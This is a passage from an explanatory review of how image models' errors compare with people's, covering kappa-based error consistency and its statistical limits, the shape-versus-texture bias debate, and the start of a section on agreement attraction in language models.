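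Training pictures also affected which models made the same mistakes. On edge pictures, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs. Its κ was only 0.10 with a copy of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs in the style of paintings. The figures were 0.59 and 0.27 for cue-conflict images but 0.71 and 0.67 for silhouettes, so the effect depended on the test. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. This would also fit the earlier finding that extra training on synthetic pictures changed Inception-v3's differences from people more than changing the design did.

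### Better than people on new distortions

By 2025 many of the older tests were no longer out-of-distribution. Large collections of web pictures already contain noisy, blurred and badly compressed ones, so a model that copes well with blur may have seen a lot of it in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore devised six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths. They tested 58 vision models and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people classified 11,400 pictures into 16 categories, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments.

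The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of similar colour replace each tile | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched: parts shift sideways and the colours separate | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
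| Checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter or darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the picture | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the picture | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models and the best people had similar scores on the first three distortions, but the models scored much higher on the other three. Li and colleagues think some of the models use the background. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly. A strip of water at the edge of the picture might be enough to suggest a boat. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test which parts of the picture the models relied on.

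The models' κ with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (or 0 to 0.4 elsewhere in the paper). Li and colleagues point out that this is similar to the range for older models, and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The κ scores are weak support for that conclusion. Only one person saw each picture, so there is no measure of how well people agree with each other to compare the models against, and on pictures this distorted, that agreement might be low. Differences in accuracy also limit κ. On the geometric shapes, for example, an average person and the best model could not have had a κ above about 0.22. The models' success on pictures that people can hardly recognise is better evidence that models and people use different information.

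### Human-level agreement on silhouettes

In a study published in August 2026, Athreya and Malladi returned to silhouettes, on which networks had already shown some progress in 2020, and used the same ten people's answers. Of the 45 models, 34 named the silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those reached the human-human ceiling for κ. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. The table shows the four models and some others for comparison.

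| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.315 |

CLIP's agreement with people came close to the ceiling, and its accuracy was about the same as theirs. SigLIP, another model trained on images with text, was more accurate but agreed with people less. Newer versions of a model did not always agree with people more, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both scored far below 4.6 on agreement.

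The test had only 80 silhouettes, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 18 of them, so its lead depends on a few pictures. GPT-5.4-Pro was only 0.004 above the ceiling, and the researchers left out six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. With 45 models in the comparison, one or two could also have reached the ceiling partly by luck. A κ of 0.589 is still far enough from zero that the result is hard to dismiss as chance agreement, but the exact rankings are much less certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may score differently.

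Part of the gain since 2020 also comes from a change in method. ResNet-50 correctly classified 54% of the silhouettes in the earlier study and 74% in this one, although people did slightly worse on the 80 silhouettes in the new test than on the full set of 160. Geirhos and colleagues used the network's existing ImageNet categories. For image models that do not answer in words, Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to determine how the model represents each category, then assigned each test silhouette to the nearest category. This method is more likely to detect what an older network can recognise. The four leading models answered in words, so their scores did not benefit from it.

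### Accuracy is still a poor guide

In 2020, standard networks were far less accurate than people on silhouettes, edge pictures and cue-conflict images. By 2026, most of the models Athreya and Malladi tested were more accurate than people on silhouettes, and a few failed on much the same silhouettes as people. Athreya and Malladi did not repeat the edge and cue-conflict tests, so their results don't show whether those few models would also fail on the same pictures as people in those tests.

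More accurate models don't reliably make more humanlike mistakes. Across the 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was only 0.38. As models improve, κ will also become less useful for comparing their mistakes with people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a study of how blurring can make models' answers more like people's, notes that κ with people must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. With a person who gets 75% right, a model that gets 99% right cannot have a κ above about 0.06. But at Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy, κ with an average person could have been as high as 0.74, so its low score mainly reflects failures on different pictures than people fail on.

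Agreement with people also depends on the task. Athreya and Malladi showed the models 500 sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with people most on silhouettes, made the same choice as most people in 40% of the sets. Always choosing the first object would have scored 39%. GPT-5.5 scored 56%. However, when the researchers who had collected the human answers repeated the test with people, the most common choice stayed the same about 86% of the time.

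## How far can an error-consistency score be trusted?

Suppose a person names 75 of 100 pictures correctly and a model names 95, and the five pictures the model misses are all among the 25 that the person misses. At that accuracy, the model's errors could not fall on a more humanlike set of pictures. Both are right on 75 pictures and both are wrong on 5, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Their expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, so κ is 0.075 / 0.275 = 0.27, which is below the human-human ceiling for cue-conflict images.

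The low score comes entirely from the difference in accuracy, which also limited κ in several of the image experiments. κ is also unstable when a system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and imprecise when there are few trials.

### Unequal accuracy and the copying model

The reading of κ as a share of copied results, which Klein and colleagues proposed, follows from the formula. Suppose B copies A's result on a share c of the items, and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy as A. B agrees with A on every copied item, and on the others only as often as chance predicts:

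observed = c + (1 − c) × expected

Subtracting the expected agreement leaves c × (1 − expected), and dividing by (1 − expected) leaves c. So κ equals c. When the accuracies differ, there is a correction factor f:

κ = c × f, where f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the copied system. In the opening example, if the model copies the person, f is 0.375 / 0.275 = 1.36 and c is 0.20, so the model copies the person's result on 20 pictures (15 right and 5 wrong) and gets the other 80 right.

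The same data fit equally well if we suppose that the person copies the model. Then f is 0.35 and c is 0.79, so the person copies the model's result on 79% of the pictures and gets the rest wrong. When the accuracies are unequal, there is therefore no single share of copied results.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time if the models being compared differ in accuracy. When p₁ is 0.5, f is 1 for every model, and κ is again the share of results copied from the person. They expect this to make κ independent of the difference in accuracy, but a model's accuracy still limits how high its κ can be. Half of the person's results are wrong, so a model that is wrong on only 5% of items can copy at most 10% of the person's results, and its κ cannot exceed 0.10.

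Another proposal, from Veli Safak in 2020, is to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow. The model in the opening example would then get the top score, but so would a model that made only one error, as long as the person made it too. Reporting κ together with both accuracies and the highest κ they allow is more informative.

### Nearly perfect and nearly hopeless systems

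If a model makes no errors, its κ with any person who makes some is exactly 0. Against a person who gets 75% right, for example, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.75. The same happens if the model is always wrong. A zero of this kind is not evidence that the two use different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues therefore require both systems to score below 100% and above chance. They need the lower limit because most right answers near chance are lucky guesses, and two systems' lucky guesses fall on the same items only by coincidence.

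Problems begin well before a system reaches 100% accuracy. The table shows how much κ changes if two equally accurate systems share one more error on a test of 100 items.

| Accuracy of both | Errors each | Change in κ from one more shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

At 95%, a single picture can make the difference between chance agreement and a respectable score.

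### How many trials are enough?

Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. For a 400-item test, this means drawing 400 items at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. κ is then calculated for the new set, and the procedure is repeated thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, which indicates how much κ might have differed with another sample of similar items.

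In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the confidence interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the gap between people and models in the 2021 model-vs-human benchmark. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it would take about 1,600 trials. With few trials and very high or very low accuracy, the bootstrapped values were also too low on average, because in some random draws one of the systems got everything right or everything wrong, and κ for those draws was 0.

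They advise experimenters to collect at least 1,000 trials from each person or model, and to aim for an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. They also recommend 50%, but participants lose motivation if they fail too often, so 75% is a compromise.

Many experiments have fallen short of this. In the 2020 study, only the cue-conflict test had more than 1,000 trials per person. Geirhos and colleagues simulated the range of κ that two unrelated systems would produce. That range can show that a κ of 0.3 is unlikely to be chance, but not whether the true value is nearer 0.2 or 0.4. Klein and colleagues also list studies that gave no confidence intervals for κ, including an early version of the LAION-C study, which two of them had co-written with Li and others. They note that the same concerns apply to CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure for language models.

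### Which earlier results survive?

Klein and colleagues then re-analysed the model-vs-human benchmark. A model's overall score in this benchmark is an average over people, distortion types and distortion strengths, so they repeated the whole calculation for each of 10,000 random draws.

People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, by more than sampling error could explain. But confidence intervals only measure sampling error, and part of this gap could come from unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, so they can reach a higher κ than a person and a model can. Dropping the conditions with very unequal accuracies would not solve this, because each model would then be scored on a different set of conditions and the scores would no longer be comparable.

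Most differences between models of similar rank did not survive, since every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The broad order was more stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the ranking from each random draw, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% swapped. (The paper gives 88% as the share that kept their order, but that does not fit its own definition of τ.)

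Brain-Score, the benchmark on which CORnet-S had done well, also uses these human answers. Klein and colleagues did not have the models' individual answers, so they simulated them with the copying model, guessing each model's accuracy from the range its κ allowed. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally humanlike. Athreya and Malladi point out that when all the models see the same pictures, it is better to calculate the difference between two models' scores in each random draw of pictures. If a draw contains many pictures that push both scores up, the difference between them changes less than either score. Klein and colleagues relied on overlap, so they may have missed some real differences.

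Athreya and Malladi's results on 80 silhouettes are also uncertain. The interval around the top score, from Claude Opus 4.6, includes the human-human ceiling, so they describe the result as parity with people. They resampled the silhouettes but kept the same ten people each time. The true uncertainty is larger, because another ten people might have produced a different ceiling.

### Equal accuracy with very few errors

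Matching the accuracies removes the first problem but can leave the other two. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built a neural network to imitate how people compare objects seen from different angles. In the mental rotation task, which the psychologists Shepard and Metzler introduced in 1971, a person sees two objects made of cubes and decides whether they are the same object or mirror images.

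The network forms a three-dimensional representation of each object, encodes it as a sequence of directions from one cube to the next (such as up, left or back), and compares the two sequences. It then either answers or rotates one object and compares again. People did the task in virtual reality, where they could turn one object with a thumbstick. Two people saw each pair of objects, so the researchers could form two groups with one answer per trial for the same 550 trials.

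The first group and the model both scored 96.18%, and the second group scored 94.73%. κ was 0.163 between the two groups, but only 0.01 between the model and the first group and 0.08 between the model and the second. Khazoum and colleagues concluded that the model does not capture people's errors. One can calculate how many errors each pair shared from the accuracies and κ values.

| Pair | Errors | Shared errors expected by chance | Shared errors | κ |
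|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second group | 21 and 29 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.163 |
| Model and first group | 21 and 21 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Model and second group | 21 and 29 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.08 |

If the model had shared two more errors with the second group, it would have agreed with that group exactly as much as the first group did.

The agreement between the groups is probably real, because groups with unrelated errors would have less than a 1% chance of sharing five or more. The three errors the model shared with the second group are much harder to interpret. Unrelated errors would produce three or more about 10% of the time, and a model that agreed with the second group as much as the first group did would share three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The single error the model shared with the first group is somewhat better evidence against humanlike errors, since a model with a true κ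 of 0.163 would share about four on average. But 0.163 is an estimate from five trials. The results favor the researchers' conclusion but don't establish it.

The task was too easy for this comparison. At 75% accuracy, 550 trials would have produced about 138 errors on each side.

The number of turns was more informative. People turned the object 1.05 times on average before answering. The model did not rotate objects that already had the same orientation. It averaged 0.71 rotations when they were 60° apart and 1.03 when they were 120° or 180° apart, close to what people did. A version that answered without rotating anything was just as accurate, at 97%, but could not reproduce this behaviour. However, the researchers designed the full model with people's turns in mind, so part of the match was built in.

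### Items that are easy or impossible for everyone

κ also depends on the mix of items. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the training procedure or the order of the training pictures. They then tested the variants on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. κ with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Even a different design made no more difference than random variation in the hardware.

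All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the photographs right and the same 14.3% wrong, so only the remaining 37.5% could reveal any difference between them. Eleven much more varied models, including CLIP and a recurrent network, showed a similar pattern. On 46.0% of the photographs, at least ten of the eleven were right, and on another 11.5%, at least ten were wrong.

Some of the shared failures came from wrong labels in the answer key. About 6% of the test photographs are mislabelled, and two systems that both recognise the object in one of these photographs will both be marked wrong. But Meding and colleagues found that wrong labels explained only a small part of the pattern.

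When they removed the photographs that were easy or impossible for all the models, κ between many pairs of models fell close to zero. They concluded that the networks differ more than the high κ had suggested. However, some of the fall results from the selection, because removing photographs on which every model had the same result removes only agreements between each pair, never disagreements.

Rounded versions of their figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose two models each get 69 of 100 photographs right and have a κ of 0.7. They then disagree on about 13 photographs. If 48 photographs are easy for every model and 14 are impossible, all 13 disagreements are among the other 38. On those 38, κ is only about 0.3, although neither model's answers have changed. The first value includes agreement about which photographs are very easy or very hard and the second excludes it, so neither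 is the single correct value.

When Meding and colleagues showed people one photograph that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, they correctly picked the easier one 81% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The photographs that every network got wrong more often had several objects, no clear main object or an odd presentation. A person might also struggle to give such a photograph the expected label. A model can therefore have a positive κ with people because some photographs are ambiguous.

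### Rankings that change with difficulty

Xu and colleagues (2026) divided up the model-vs-human pictures by how hard people found them. A given amount of blur and a given amount of noise have no common unit, so they measured both by their effect on human accuracy. They converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and calculated:

difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

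The mean logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced accuracy to 75% (a logit of 1.10) would score about −3.7, whether it was blur or noise. A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups: little or no effect, mild, severe, and extreme. People did no better than chance in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with models.

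The paper compared 31 models with people by averaging each model's κ and misclassification agreement, then dividing by the same average for pairs of people. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, ranked high at both mild and severe distortion. In the ranking tests, convolutional networks were significantly closer to people than vision transformers at mild distortion, and significantly further from people at severe distortion (p < 0.01 for both). The paper's abstract reports this order correctly, but its introduction reverses it. At mild distortion, vision transformers had a higher κ than convolutional networks only on blurred pictures.

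A benchmark that averages over all strengths of distortion would hide this reversal. But unequal accuracy could produce a similar reversal, because pictures that are equally hard for people are not equally hard for every model. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models on the easier pictures, which could lower their κ with people. Convolutional networks did badly on some of the severely distorted pictures, especially blurred ones, which would lower their κ. Dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for these differences in accuracy, because people's accuracies are similar.

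Misclassification agreement uses only the pictures that both systems got wrong, so it does not have the same limit. At severe distortion, convolutional networks scored very low on this measure too, so low accuracy alone probably does not explain their poor match with people there. Their advantage at mild distortion is less certain, because it came mainly from κ and the models made few errors on those pictures.

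## Do image models recognise objects by texture where people use shape?

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a classifier could name the animal from either. Error consistency can show that a network and a person fail on different pictures, but it can't show which of these cues each of them used. Before 2018, a common view was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Some findings did not fit this view. Networks could classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its texture. (Texture here means a pattern that looks much the same across a whole region, such as fur, or many bottles standing side by side.)

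In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used images in which texture and shape conflicted, and concluded that the networks relied on texture while people relied on shape. This became one of the most influential claims about how image models differ from people, but later studies have questioned both the test and the conclusion.

### The cue-conflict experiment

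The researchers took 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, all from the same 16 categories. They combined the photographs with the textures by style transfer, which adjusts a picture until a neural network's responses to it match one image in layout and another in style. "Style" here means which small features occur together, regardless of where they are. The resulting cue-conflict images include one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

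These are the images that the 2020 study of error consistency later reused, along with the answers of the same ten people. There are five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, so the analysis of shape and texture used the other 1,200. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias counts only the answers that name one of the two categories in the image:

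shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. A standard ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks had between 17% and 43%.

The experiment compares errors on items for which the two strategies give different answers. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so scores on the original pictures could not show which cue a network was using. A network that goes by shape labels the cat with elephant skin "cat", while one that goes by texture labels it "elephant". The particular wrong answer identifies the rule, as it does for the pupil who writes 26 for 52 − 38.

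Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that their ResNet-50 named the texture on 48% of these strange pictures, the shape on 12%, and neither on the other 40%. The texture clearly influenced its answers, because a network that was merely confused would spread its answers evenly over all 16 categories and name the texture about 6% of the time.

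To find out whether this preference was built into the network, Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design on a stylised version of ImageNet. They repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's surface would no longer help to identify it. To check that this had worked, they tested a network that can only use patches nine pixels wide. Its five best guesses included the right answer for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10% of the stylised ones.

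The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blur. On ordinary ImageNet photographs its accuracy was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard version, but training on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones removed this loss. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the standard network may be taking a shortcut. If texture is enough to classify the training photographs, the network can do well in training without learning much else.

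### The role of training data

Hermann and colleagues tested more directly whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, with shape as the correct answer in some runs and texture in others. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of a different letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" differed only in size. On these images, the networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

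Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in ordinary ImageNet training. Programmers usually train a network on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no complete outline. When they used central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. It rose further when they altered the colours of the training pictures and added blur and noise. The table shows the cumulative effect of such changes on a ResNet-50, in percent.

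| Training | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour changes, blur and noise added | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Stronger alterations and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The network named the shape more than three times as often at the end as at the start, so its shape bias did not rise only because it ignored texture. Changing the network's design or its training task had much smaller effects. The researchers could also recover more shape information from the network's later layers than its answers reflected. They concluded that the difference between people and these networks may come mainly from the pictures they see, and less from how they work internally.

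### Problems with the images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test favoured texture answers from networks and shape answers from people, and they describe three flaws in the test.

One problem is that the texture cues contain shape. In an image that combines a boat's shape with a chair texture, contours and parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to these small shapes. Many of the man-made objects have the same problem, because the original study used crowds of objects as textures.

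Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence gets much more evidence for texture than for shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background, and shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised pictures.

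The remaining flaw is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the 16 objects, which may have prompted them to match shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also asked another ten people to ignore the shape and answer by texture, and these people still had a substantial shape bias. But this group used the same icons, so the result does not settle the objection.

People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which extends Cohen's κ to more than two people. It was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images and 0.29 for the textures. If people often can't tell what a texture is meant to be, they will choose the shape whatever their usual strategy. The 95.9% figure therefore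 probably overestimates how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear, though they may still prefer it.

### Problems with the ratio

Shape bias also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

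The shape-bias ratio can rise as a model gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, the networks' ImageNet accuracy fell but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On a new set of test images, the same networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. The cue-conflict test considers only a few of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. With this restricted set, the convolutional networks in the study gave shape answers 20% of the time and texture answers 30% of the time on average, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. With all the categories, the averages were 4% and 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%.

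Kim and colleagues built their new test from separate images of shapes and textures. It has ten categories that people identify mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they identify mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, a model scores 1 if the right category is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. The model's average score on the shape images is its shape sensitivity, and its average on the texture images is its texture sensitivity. A ResNet-50's texture preference (texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities) was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

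This result shows that the network can use either cue when it appears alone and is easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where both cues are present and a network might still rely on texture. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, which the researchers selected partly because networks could recognise them, so a score near 0.5 could change if they had selected different categories.

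### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories instead of images with conflicting cues. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves edges. Twenty people chose among written category names, with no icons.

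The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling small tiles of an image leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like a texture bias.

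The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the title of their paper. By their measurements on a similar setting, the filter left about half of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing the 80% and the 28% in the table therefore means comparing a moderate loss of texture with a severe loss of shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges between tiles. These edges don't occur in ordinary photographs and could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

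People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did. The experiment provides little evidence about the use of overall shape. People kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, presumably because a single tile can contain something as informative as a cat's face. If people hardly need the overall arrangement to name these photographs, the test can't show whether a network is able to use it.

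Models with the same architecture can also learn to rely on different cues. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and medical images, and found that the satellite models relied more on texture and the medical ones more on colour. This fits the earlier evidence that training data matters.

### One set of pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues tested directly whether image models use overall shape. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with each pair built from the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A system that ignores the arrangement must give the same answer for both pictures, so it can't get both right.

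There were 72 such pairs, showing nine kinds of animal. The score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Model | Pairs right, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, limited to patches 33 pixels wide | 4 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 17% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled pictures | 17 | 24% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures | 44 | 61% |
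| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on pictures with text | 56 | 78% |

The highest-scoring models came close to people. SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labelled pictures had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75% and 76%, so their scores on ordinary photographs did not reflect a large difference in how they recognise objects.

A model is unlikely to be relying on the new edges where rearranged pieces meet instead of on the animal as a whole. BagNet, a network restricted to small patches, could use those edges too, and it did hardly better than chance.

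A low score is harder to interpret. ResNet-50's could partly reflect trouble with painted animals in general, because a model that recognised 41% of the pictures would get both right in about 17% of pairs if its successes within a pair were unrelated. But ResNet-50's internal responses also differed from those of the best models. Even in the final layer, they were more alike for a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces than for two wolves made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another of the top models, the responses to the two wolves were more alike by the later layers.

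Networks trained on stylised pictures had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts, but did hardly any better on the anagrams. The same was true of networks given adversarial training, which makes them resistant to tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised shape bias on cue-conflict images without making networks more sensitive to shape. A network can therefore get a high shape bias because it has stopped following texture, without having learned to use the arrangement of an object's parts.

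### Training on an infant's view

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to produce a more humanlike strategy by changing the order in which a network receives visual detail. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision improves over years. The researchers collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and processed the training pictures to match, so that the network was trained first on what a young infant might make out and then on increasingly sharp and colourful pictures.

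An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34. A mild treatment raised this to 0.70 and also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 63% to 65%. An intermediate treatment raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The strongest treatment raised shape bias to 0.90, which is within the human range.

Contrast affected shape bias most. A network trained with only the contrast part of the treatment had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for one trained with only the blur. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts in a picture mostly mark the structure of objects, while weak ones mostly belong to textures. Shuffling the order of the developmental stages also lowered shape bias.

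Lu and colleagues' other test is more informative, given the problems with shape bias. It uses scenes whose parts together form a larger, recognisable shape, and records whether a model names the shape or the scene. The network with the strongest treatment named the shape in 36% of the images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised pictures. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, to look for the shape, and the two models named it in 15% and 21% of the images respectively. The treatment evidently changed more than how the network chose between two answers on cue-conflict images. The network still failed to name almost two thirds of the shapes, though Lu and colleagues say people recognise such shapes effortlessly.

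### What survives of the texture claim?

Some researchers still attribute the difference to network design. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks which process a picture in a single pass will remain biased towards texture however much data they have, and that only new architectures can change this. But the same ResNet-50 design can have a shape bias of 20% or 90% depending on its training data, which is strong evidence against this claim. It is more plausible that design contributes, since all the best models on the anagrams were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture to each other at every stage. Design is not enough by itself, however, because the vision transformer trained on labelled pictures got only 17 pairs right. Infant-like training also improved a convolutional network's recognition of large shapes without changing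 its design.

A study from Biyu He's group at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, tested a much wider range of networks. According to the news article *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the researchers varied overall shape, internal parts and texture separately, and more than 200 networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. This seems to conflict with Athreya and Malladi's finding that 34 of 45 models named silhouettes more accurately than people did. The difference could come from the choice of pictures and models, or from how each group obtained answers from the networks. Low accuracy on outlines would show only that a network uses overall shape poorly, not that it uses texture instead.

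Outlines are also only part of shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that contours inside an object, shading and shadows convey its shape too, though it still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views matched human accuracy on tasks that require people to judge three-dimensional shape.

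The evidence supports the narrower claim that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training rely heavily on local detail and use the arrangement of an object's parts much less than people do. Local detail includes small pieces of shape as well as texture, so when such a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, this shows that local detail outweighed the outline, but not that the detail was purely texture. The claim does not extend to all image models, because some vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures or on pictures with text come close to people in recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts.

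## Do language models make the same grammatical mistakes as people?

An English verb agrees with its subject, so "the key to the cabinets" takes "is". But people sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are rusty", matching the verb to the plural noun next to it. Psychologists call this mistake agreement attraction and the distracting noun an attractor. A sentence with an attractor works like a cue-conflict image, because different strategies give different answers. A system that only looks at the nearest noun will choose "is" after "the key to the cabinet" but "are" after "the key to the cabinets", while a system that identifies the subject will choose "is" after both.

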